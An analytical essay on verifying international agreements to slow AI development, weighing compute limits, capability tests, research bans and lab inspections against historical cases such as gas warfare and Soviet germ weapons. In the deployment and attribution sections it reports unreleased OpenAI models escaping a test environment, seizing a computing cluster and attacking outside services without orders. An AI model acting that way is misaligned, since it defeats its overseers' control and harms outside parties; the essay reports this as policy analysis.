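Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a treaty fixes the limit at 10^26 operations. After one year, a run of that size achieves what would have taken 6 × 10^26 at the start. After two years, it achieves what once took

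10^26 × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10^27.

The treaty permits the equivalent of 36 times as much training as it originally did, even though nobody has broken or amended it. The limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 to be as strict as it was at first.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which would make the corrected limit after two years 1.1 × 10^25, four times as high. Two governments could therefore agree to correct for progress and still disagree about what the limit should be.

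A compute limit of 10^26 might not restrain much even now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than that. backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on compute in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may still have used more.

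MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the growth in what developers can train under a fixed compute limit. Its main limit is also only a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If the research restrictions failed completely and algorithms became six times more efficient each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within that limit in a little over seven months.

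The draft therefore provides for revision. A technical body can propose new thresholds based on tests of the models that the limits allow. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A review conference would also meet every three years.

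Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to relax it. Consensus does stop either country from raising the written limit alone. But as algorithms improve, the same limit allows more capable AI, so either country could loosen the agreement by refusing to lower the limit.

### Tested capabilities

A limit on what a model can do would not drift this way. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

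Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A cap on loss could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

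Direct tests of ability, for example in cyberattacks or AI research, come closer to measuring the danger. But every score has a margin of error, so a test may not settle whether a model near the limit has crossed it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on a general index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty banned models above 155, two governments could reach opposite conclusions from these figures about whether Gemini 3 Pro was banned.

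The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with and without carefully optimised prompts, tools and supporting software. A model could pass the test in January and fail it in June because someone had found a better way to use it, and its developer would then have crossed the line without any further training. A LessWrong post on a 2024 release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, raised a related worry that official testers with limited access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later find.

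Testing isn't getting easier either. In a November 2026 post, the evaluation group METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Capability lines without a test are even worse, because a rival can't safely retaliate over a term that only the other side can define. The LessWrong post also described how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression of a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. This was never a firm public promise. In the comments on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have an internal definition under which the new model was compatible with the commitment.

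### Kinds of research

MIRI's draft restricts research because a cap on compute would otherwise leave progress through better algorithms untouched. Article VIII covers four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
- methods of distributed training that would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
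- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division would classify each restricted activity as banned or controlled (allowed under monitoring). It could also move the boundaries, subject to the council's veto. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

These resemble Schelling's qualitative lines, but "significantly" and "dramatically" are matters of degree. A paper that cuts the cost of training by 5% might fall just below the line, but thirty such papers would cut the cost by nearly four fifths if their savings compounded.

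Safety research is especially hard to separate from capability research. Kaplan notes that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to be honest and harmless as well as to code. A government that saw a rival running a large reinforcement-learning experiment could not tell from the method alone whether its purpose was safety or capability, and the researchers themselves might truthfully say it was both.

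In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will sort every activity correctly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also largely ignore activities that use little compute. The clearest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but then companies could not move their computing power to safety work. If their definition proved hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

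Ignoring small-scale research makes the rule much easier to apply, but it is risky because one good idea can substitute for many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed for training about sevenfold.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research, in one example cutting it from 66% to 20%. This gives the parties a number to check, but the number depends on which research counts as capability research, and a company near the limit would have a strong incentive to classify its work as safety research.

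### Automation of AI research

IFP concedes that "pacing" is a vague term. It wants to base the line on the automation of AI research but leaves the thresholds to later analysis. The thresholds might depend, for example, on the speed of automated research or the kinds of capability it is meant to produce.

The share of research that AI performs is an obvious candidate, and it is among the measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But the share depends on whether research is counted in tasks or hours. Suppose AI does 90 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people do ten tasks that take ten hours each. AI has then done 90% of the tasks but only 47% of the work in hours. Under a limit of 50%, the laboratory is far over if tasks are counted and just under if hours are. Honest observers could also disagree about who did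 the research, since people might formally approve experiments that AI designs, runs and interprets.

A threshold based on the effects of automation would have to rely on conflicting data. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest capabilities have improved faster with its recent Mythos models. Epoch AI's tests, however, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Anthropic has nevertheless set itself a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that for 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed two weeks as hopelessly inadequate, but a longer wait would have the same problem of definition. The rule gives an exact number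 of days but no exact definition of when training ends, which models advance the frontier or which research aims at capabilities, and a rival that wanted to reciprocate would need to know all three.

### Deployment

A limit on deployment would forbid developers from releasing certain models to the public. This is probably the nearest equivalent of "no gas", since a public release is hard to miss. Use inside the company and early access for selected customers fall just short of a public release, and governments could disagree about how many outside users make a release.

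The limit's greater weakness is that it still lets the company build the model and use it internally. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. A ban on public release would not have applied to them. A company could also keep its best model private and use it to build a better one, which is the acceleration a pause is supposed to prevent.

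### Whether a crude line is good enough

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits by arguing that they prevent disputes over what words mean. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The number was arbitrary, but both governments could state it exactly.

A numerical limit avoids disputes over wording, but the parties can still disagree about measurement. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a treaty's cap on the yield of nuclear tests, while seismologists disagreed about how to estimate yields from tremors. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on new verification measures.

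Schelling's argument doesn't rule out a crude limit. It applies most strongly to tacit agreements, and even there Schelling thought the parties must sometimes accept an unfair or needlessly inconvenient line because they can't coordinate on any other. A compute limit that bans some harmless models would be such a line.

Setting the limit low also makes mistakes less dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at 10^26 operations and the limit is 10^24. A dispute over a factor of two then hardly affects anyone's safety, so a government can ask questions before it retaliates. A run large enough to be dangerous would be a hundred times the limit, and its developer could hardly blame a misreading. But this works only while the margin lasts, and sixfold yearly progress would use it up in a little over two and a half years.

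How often the parties revise the limit therefore matters as much as where they first set it. If progress is sixfold a year, an unchanged limit becomes 2.4 times as permissive in six months and 216 times as permissive in the three years between MIRI's review conferences. The parties could write regular reductions into the treaty. Cancelling a reduction would then require both governments to agree, so neither could block one with a veto. The scheduled reductions would sometimes be too large and sometimes too small, but neither side could loosen the limit by doing nothing.

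On these terms, a crude compute limit looks workable for a few years, though less so if progress comes in sudden jumps. The reply is much weaker for limits on research categories and degrees of automation, because the parties have no agreed unit in which to set a low limit or reduce it on a schedule.

### How to tell whether a line is clear enough

The parties could try out a threshold before relying on it. Experts from both countries would separately classify the same case files, such as training logs, test results and research plans, including many close to the threshold. Westover and Sheffield want reasonable experts to largely agree on how their definition classifies activities, and a trial would show how often they do. Some files should come in two versions that differ only in whether they attribute the conduct to the United States or China. If the experts' classifications changed with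 the country named, the threshold would be too vague to justify retaliation.

Even occasional false disputes weaken restraint, so agreement on what counts as a violation would have to be very high in the cases most likely to arise, and would matter less in hypothetical ones. Repeated measurements of the same model would also need to give the same verdict. A separate team should try to build the most capable model it can without crossing the line. If that model could reach a capability the parties meant to forbid, the line would need to move, even if the rule was clear.

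Governments could start such a trial for training compute with company records of past runs, but somebody would have to define the unit before they could start one for automation.

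## Detecting a violation

Two governments that agree on what counts as a violation still have to find out when one happens. In war they usually find out quickly, because most violations have a victim. A secret training run harms nobody while it is under way, so a rival would have to look for it, and most of the proposed detection methods don't exist yet.

### Violations with witnesses

Soldiers who survive a gas attack know that the enemy has used gas, and their government soon knows too. That is enough for reciprocity, because a victim can retaliate without convincing anyone else. Bringing outside pressure on the violator takes longer. In the Iran-Iraq War, outside experts first documented a gas attack more than three years after Iran's first allegation.

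By November 1980, two months after Iraq invaded, Tehran Radio was reporting chemical bombing at Susangerd, according to *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War* (1984), by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Few people abroad took such reports seriously at first. In August 1982 the press quoted American officials as "confident" that Iraq had no deadly chemical weapons, only tear gas. Iran also weakened its case by making some claims that nobody could confirm, including claims of germ warfare, and by giving different dates for the first attacks. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* gives the Iranian date as January 1981, two months after the broadcast.

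Iran first complained to the United Nations on 3 November 1983. According to its UN mission's *Annex to the letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002), it sent 15 more letters before the Secretary-General sent four specialists. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) gives their findings. The team set out for Tehran on 13 March 1984. The Iranians told them that Iraqi aircraft had bombed a desert position at Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh at about eleven that morning. The team reached it the next afternoon and supervised the sampling of an unexploded bomb, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas. The specialists submitted their report on 21 March, eight days after the attack.

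So confirmation was quick once somebody investigated. Almost all of the delay came earlier, while Iran held off on making a formal complaint and other governments on investigating. Iraq denied everything and suggested that the gas victims in Tehran's hospitals had been injured somewhere other than the front.

Violations behind the lines can stay hidden even from the victims' government. In the spring of 1940, the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners. When Germany announced in April 1943 that it had found mass graves at Katyn, the Soviet Union blamed the Germans, and it did not admit the killings until 1990. Prison camps are the part of war most like a closed laboratory, because the only witnesses are the people who run them and the prisoners, who can't leave.

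### What can stay hidden in AI development

Chips and the buildings that house them are the hardest part of an AI programme to hide. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and are visible in satellite photographs, and public companies' spending can be traced. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A secret state programme would publish no accounts, but it would still need the buildings and the power.

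It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Those estimates came from people who follow the industry closely, and Anthropic's silence was enough to make them wrong. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

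Errors in that direction might lead a government relying on such estimates to accuse a rival of breaking a treaty's compute limit when the rival had kept to it. The government might also search for very large training runs and overlook a smaller one that was just as dangerous.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since about February the loss had been falling seven times as fast as it had from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders learned of this about nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI published the data. The losses were measured on a single test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, and larger training runs or better data could explain some of the change, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone. But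 a rival would have had trouble detecting any of these causes from outside.

Finally, a company can finish a model and not release it. Kaplan's charts included three such models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the latest scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a lag between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain. Kaplan called the disclosure "responding in kind" to OpenAI's, published twelve days earlier. This is a small instance of reciprocity between rivals, but each company chose what to reveal and nobody outside could check it.

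### How good detection has to be

The condition for restraint assumed that a rival always learns of a violation after L months. In practice, discovery depends partly on luck. Suppose that in each month of a secret violation the rival has a chance p of discovering it, and that after discovery both sides violate the limit for good. Let V be the total value of cheating. The violator gets T this month. From next month it gets R forever if the rival has found out, and otherwise it faces the same gamble again:

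V = T + δ[pR/(1−δ) + (1−p)V].

Keeping the limit is worth C/(1−δ). This is at least as much as V if

p ≥ (1−δ)(T−C) / [δ(C−R)].

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.95, the rival needs at least a 5.3% chance of discovering a violation each month to deter it. If the payoff for violating alone rises to T = 10, the rival needs at least an 18.4% chance.

Several methods can reach that figure together even if none does alone. If three methods work independently and each has a 7% chance of discovering the violation in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. Methods that rely on the same company records would add less because they are not independent.

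The formula also assumes that retaliation works however late it comes. A developer that needs only four months to secure its advantage cares about the chance of being discovered in that time. If the chance of discovery is 20% a month, the developer has a 41% chance of finishing undiscovered.

### Registers, inspections and records

The proposed methods differ a good deal in what they could reveal:

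| Method | Chips and data centres | What the chips are doing | Better algorithms | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data-centre inspection | At known sites | Partly | No | No |
| Records of training runs | Partly | Yes, if complete | Partly | Partly |
| Inspectors in laboratories | At sites they visit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
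| Intelligence | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

To build a register of chips, governments could start by requiring manufacturers to hand over their production and sales records, since very few companies supply advanced AI chips. Inspectors would then compare the number of chips sold with the number in declared data centres. For chips already in circulation, Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting by owners, monitoring of power consumption, and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. No international register exists. In August 2026 IFP was still urging the US government to track where American companies' chips are sold.

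Such a register would have to be nearly complete. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft, needs about 320 for the same period. If there were five million chips and the register were 99% complete, it would miss 50,000. Working together in one place, those could do 10^26 operations in about 58 days and 10^24 in 14 hours. The missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, but the example suggests that a low compute limit makes violations much harder to detect, even though it makes disputes over wording less dangerous.

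Better algorithms also make violations harder to detect. backslashN points out that one published plan would have let developers share their algorithms openly, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters too.

Data-centre inspection would go further by checking what the chips are doing. The simpler version tries to establish that they are used only for inference, which means running trained models, and only with models the agreement permits. Inspectors could record some of a model's inputs and outputs, run the permitted model again on the same inputs, and see whether the results match. Companies could also supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its data. Inspectors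 would still have to account for any undeclared computing.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on checks that chips are running inference and not training. Such checks suit a complete ban on training, but an agreement that allowed some training would need inspectors to verify that each run stayed within its limits, which is harder. Inference and training also overlap, because in reinforcement learning developers train a model on answers it has produced. Neither kind of inspection is ready for use between rival states. IFP's recommendations include hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre, all of which have yet to be set up.

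Records of training runs could reveal more about research. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An independent auditor would check them.

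Companies already keep much of this information, but no treaty gives a foreign government access to it. Dean and Larsen also consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to misreport. They think additional measures could cut the error to about 6%. If that is a share of all compute, the error is still large. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by late 2026, and 6% of that is $2.4 billion, more than five times what the company spent in all of 2023.

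### Insiders, spies and the Soviet germ programme

Registers and records cover only what a developer declares. Detecting undeclared projects depends on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. An engineer inside a secret laboratory knows what it is for, which a satellite photograph can't establish. But governments can't make whistleblowers come forward when they need them, and whistleblowing works worst where employees have most to fear from the state. A Chinese engineer who told the US government about a secret state project, for example, would risk far more than losing a job. In the United States, California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees of large AI developers, and IFP wants Congress to legislate as well.

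Intelligence agencies can photograph buildings, intercept messages and recruit people. They are the only check in the table that already operates between rivals on a large scale, although IFP thinks American agencies still need to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute. Their knowledge is often uncertain. Even with an intelligence service, American officials in 1982 thought Iraq had only tear gas. A government may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source.

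The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long these methods can take. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it that April and in the following years created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as a cover for weapons work. The programme was expanding when the convention came into force in March 1975, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

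In the 1970s American intelligence suspected some Soviet sites of biological weapons work, but a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government raised the outbreak with Moscow in March 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

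The decisive evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see and denied making weapons, but Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Pasechnik defected about 175 months after the convention entered into force. In the earlier calculations, restraint survived a detection delay of at most 68 months, assuming very patient governments and a modest gain from cheating. American intelligence suspected a violation much sooner, and the US government asked about Sverdlovsk after 60 months, but the Soviet government offered an innocent explanation and nobody could inspect the site.

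AI developers would find it harder to hide their equipment than a biological weapons program would, because the chips for frontier training, unlike fermenters, are not ordinary industrial goods. But an AI project might need to stay secret for only a few months.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

The Soviet case is a reason to station inspectors inside facilities before anyone suspects a violation. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, propose doing this on a large scale, which they call whole-lab inspection. American inspectors would work in Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors in American ones. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and data on how the company uses its chips. They could also walk around offices and data centres and question employees.

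Inspectors would begin with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were forbidden research. They could measure how much post-training had improved a model, and examine the post-training data to see which skills it was meant to teach. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision. Because no team could read all the records, AI systems would search them and flag suspicious activity for people to review.

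Choussat and Khoja wrote the proposal as a reply to sceptics who think a verified slowdown is years away. The sceptics argue that no country will accept monitoring that exposes its trade secrets, and that the tools for protecting those secrets are immature and might not withstand a determined state. Choussat and Khoja answer that human inspectors don't need such tools, and point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. They also argue that companies already lose trade secrets through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage, so inspection would expose little that a rival could not get anyway.

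This answers the claim that verification has to wait for new technology, but it is less convincing on how reliable the inspectors' findings would be. Unlike a warhead, a log is written by the company being inspected, so its value depends on whether inspectors can check it against chips and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, but the inspectors would then be relying on the company they are checking. The trusted outside systems that Choussat and Khoja also mention seem the better choice.

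A bigger gap is the site nobody declared. Whole-lab inspection needs a good chip register to find it, and would inherit the register's errors.

The proposal depends heavily on the claim about trade secrets, for which Choussat and Khoja offer reasons but no measurements. If they are right, a company loses little by letting inspectors in. A secret violator would also gain less, because its rival would soon acquire its methods. IFP, however, wants the government to help companies protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The better this protection works, the more a company has to lose from inspection.

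No government has agreed to anything of the kind, and Choussat and Khoja say political will is what is missing. The nearest prospect is a voluntary plan by Anthropic to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. This could provide useful experience of outsiders working inside a laboratory, but evaluators whom a company invites are in a very different position from officials of a rival power.

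### When openness is dangerous

Inspections may expose a state to attack, which could be worse than losing trade secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals should often prefer to agree on lower levels of weapons, because arms races are expensive. They attribute the rarity of such agreements mainly to monitoring. A state will sign only if it can see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but what its inspectors see may also help it to attack that rival.

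An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow enough openness to reveal cheating. If either side cannot, the rivals cannot have the limit even if both want it.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Its leaders had reason to fear that inspections would reveal how the regime protected itself, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed sites belonging to its security services. Governments reasonably took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but they were largely wrong.

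The risk that inspection poses to a state developing AI depends on what inspectors need to see. Disclosing the location of a large data centre reveals little, since satellites can photograph it. Details of its networks and security are more sensitive. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a state whose rival refused inspection could slow the rival down by sabotaging its training runs. Inspectors with access to code and logs would learn things that make such sabotage easier, so a government might reasonably worry that admitting them would help a rival plan an attack.

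Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, but inspectors can test it on the company's machines without taking a copy. Algorithms are harder to protect, because an inspector must understand a training method to judge whether it is forbidden, and can't forget it afterwards. If the agreement later collapsed, the inspector's government would resume the race with that knowledge.

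This is another reason to prefer a limit on compute to a limit on kinds of research. Inspectors can check the number and use of chips without learning much about methods, so v is fairly low. A research limit would require them to inspect nearly the whole lab. But a compute limit alone loosens as algorithms improve, so governments may have to choose between a rule they can verify safely and one that will last.

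The leader would also have more to lose, because it has more secrets worth stealing. Scher and colleagues accept that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead and risk leaks. But Coe and Vaynman's argument is about exposure to attack, and a leaked algorithm doesn't by itself make a country easier to attack. It would come close to doing so if a lead in AI brought a decisive military advantage. The trade-off would then be worst when both sides most needed an agreement.

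### Whose violation it is

Finding a violation does not establish who committed it. The UN specialists of 1984 had instructions to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and the Security Council's condemnation that month named no culprit. *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists* reports that a UN mission that visited in February and March 1986 did name Iraq. Even after that, responsibility could become unclear again. After gas killed civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja in March 1988, a US spokesman accused Iraq but added that Iran might have used chemical shells too, according to The Trench.

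A forbidden training run would be easier to trace in one respect, because a data centre has an address and an owner, but it may still be unclear whether the owner's government knew. In the IILJ chapters, Morrow uses the word "noise" for a side's inability to be sure what the other has done. Crimes by individual soldiers are a major source of noise. There was less of it with gas because commanders controlled the supply.

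Frontier AI is closer to gas on this point, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and each can be held to account far more easily than an army of conscripts. But unlike a government department, a company has its own reasons to cheat, such as competition with other companies in the same country, and its government might learn of the violation no sooner than the rival did.

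AI agents add a source of noise with no real counterpart in gas warfare. In July 2026, OpenAI models took over a company computing cluster without any manager ordering it. If agents can start large jobs on their own, a government that detects such a job may have to ask whether any person decided to run it.

The resemblance to gas will also fade if capable models come to need fewer chips to train. If better algorithms cut the number needed by a factor of six each year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 900 in two years. Many more organisations could then commit the violation, and policing them would become more like disciplining individual soldiers.

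Governments could reduce the problem by accepting responsibility for every developer on their territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does something similar for private activity in space. A rival would then not need to prove that a violation was official policy, and each government would have a strong reason to watch its own companies. But one reckless company could end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

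Intent also matters less than it does on a battlefield. A state gains nothing when a soldier murders a prisoner against orders, but a government could seize and use a forbidden model that a company had trained against orders. The rival would care less about who ordered the training than about what the government did next. Stopping the run and admitting inspectors would be good evidence that the company had acted alone. Deleting the model would be stronger evidence, although nobody could prove that no copy survived.

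## What one violation can gain

A violation is more tempting the more it gains and the longer the gain lasts. Most wartime violations brought only a passing advantage, but a few governments thought a violation would decide the war. The prospect of discovery does not deter a government that expects to win first. In AI development, a lead could outlast the violation that produced it and might even grow, although measurable leads today are only a few months.

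### A war as a series of battles

In the IILJ chapters, Morrow describes a war as a series of battles. Each one moves the winner a step closer to total victory, and either side can surrender before the next. Violating the laws of war makes an army more likely to win a battle but increases the harm to its own side. A government gains from ordering violations if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing the battle, is greater than the added harm.

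The supplementary chapter puts this in symbols. Let k be a side's position on the line from total defeat to total victory, and V(k) the value of fighting on from there. Ordering violations costs d and raises the chance of winning the battle by r. Morrow shows that the side will violate if

V(k+1) − V(k−1) > d/r.

The left side is the value of winning the war minus the value of losing it. The costs and benefits of violations both rise in proportion to the number of soldiers who commit them, so the best policy is to order either all soldiers to commit violations or none.

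A small example shows how the temptation changes during a war. Suppose two armies are evenly matched and total defeat lies five steps from total victory. Victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and every battle costs each side 0.04. If neither side commits violations, the values are:

| Steps from total victory | Value of fighting on | Value of winning the next battle rather than losing it |
|---|---|---|
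| 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If a violation lowers a side's payoff by d = 0.05 and raises its chance of winning a battle by r = 0.1, d/r is 0.5, and only a side one step from victory will commit violations. Winning a battle at that point makes the enemy surrender, whereas winning one early in the war mostly leads to more battles.

If the loss from a violation is only 0.02, d/r is 0.2, and violating is already worthwhile two or three steps from victory, where an even war would begin. A government in that position has no reason to wait, because violating from the start would give it better odds in every battle.

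An agreement backed by retaliation can hold such a government back, but it is weakest near the end of the war. Suppose the enemy answers a violation with one round of mutual violation, which leaves the first side 0.07 worse off. Two steps from victory, keeping the agreement is worth more than breaking it (0.36 against about 0.32). One step from victory, breaking it is worth slightly more (about 0.66 against 0.64). The punishment is the same size in both cases, but the side suffers it only if the war continues, and one step from victory a violation has a 60% chance of ending the war at once.

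The temptation to commit a violation can shrink as victory approaches if one side is far more likely to win each battle, so the draft's claim that it grows whatever the balance of forces is too strong. Suppose one army has an 80% chance of winning each battle and the other fights on regardless. The value of winning the next battle falls from 0.76 to 0.14 as the stronger army approaches victory, because it would probably recover from a defeat. So the model predicts last-minute violations mainly in close or costly wars. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an agreement is most fragile when two evenly matched rivals both think the next AI model might settle the contest.

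### Gas and the submarine gamble

Armies that used gas usually gained little that lasted. At Ypres in 1915, chlorine broke the French line, but the German army had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Allied soldiers improvised masks within days. Some other violations had lasting effects, such as France's seizure of German merchant ships.

With its submarine campaign of 1917, Germany bet that one violation could win the war. The rules at sea required a submarine to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. Germany had begun sinking ships without warning in 1915 and again in 1916, and had backed down both times under American pressure. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the Admiralty Staff, argued for a third attempt in a memorandum to Field Marshal Hindenburg.

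Holtzendorff calculated that Britain's supplies depended on 10.75 million tons of shipping. Submarines free to sink anything would destroy 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. They would also frighten away 1.2 million of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping. Britain would lose 39% of the total and, he predicted, have to sue for peace before 1 August. A more limited campaign would sink 400,000 tons a month and cut shipping by only 18%.

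The result would be war with the United States, which Holtzendorff wanted to avoid but was prepared to accept. He argued that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers because there would be no ships to carry them, and that the Americans were unlikely to fight on alone once Britain had made peace. On this reasoning, Germany would incur most of d in Morrow's model only after it had won.

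Holtzendorff also thought that without the campaign the war would end in mutual exhaustion, which would be fatal for Germany. That belief can make a gamble attractive even at poor odds. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and fighting on within the rules 0.2. A violation that leads to either victory or defeat is then better than fighting on if it has more than a 20% chance of success. If fighting on were worth 0.6, the chance would have to be above 60%.

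The campaign began on 1 February 1917. 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016) gives the losses, here rounded to the nearest thousand tons:

| 1917 | Forecast | Sunk (German figures) | Sunk (British figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 600,000 | 520,000 | 497,000 |
| March | 600,000 | 564,000 | 553,000 |
| April | 600,000 | 860,000 | 868,000 |
| May | 600,000 | 616,000 | 590,000 |
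| June | 600,000 | 697,000 | 674,000 |
| Five months | 3,000,000 | 3,258,000 | 3,182,000 |

The submarines sank more than Holtzendorff had promised, but Britain still did not ask for peace. The historian Holger Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, attributes this mainly to British adjustments that the German experts had not foreseen. Britain needed 15,000 tons of grain a day, which four ships could carry, so the government gave grain priority over other cargo. Bakers mixed other flours with the wheat flour, and farmers ploughed up grassland. From late April the navy escorted merchant ships in convoys. Of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy, only 393 were lost.

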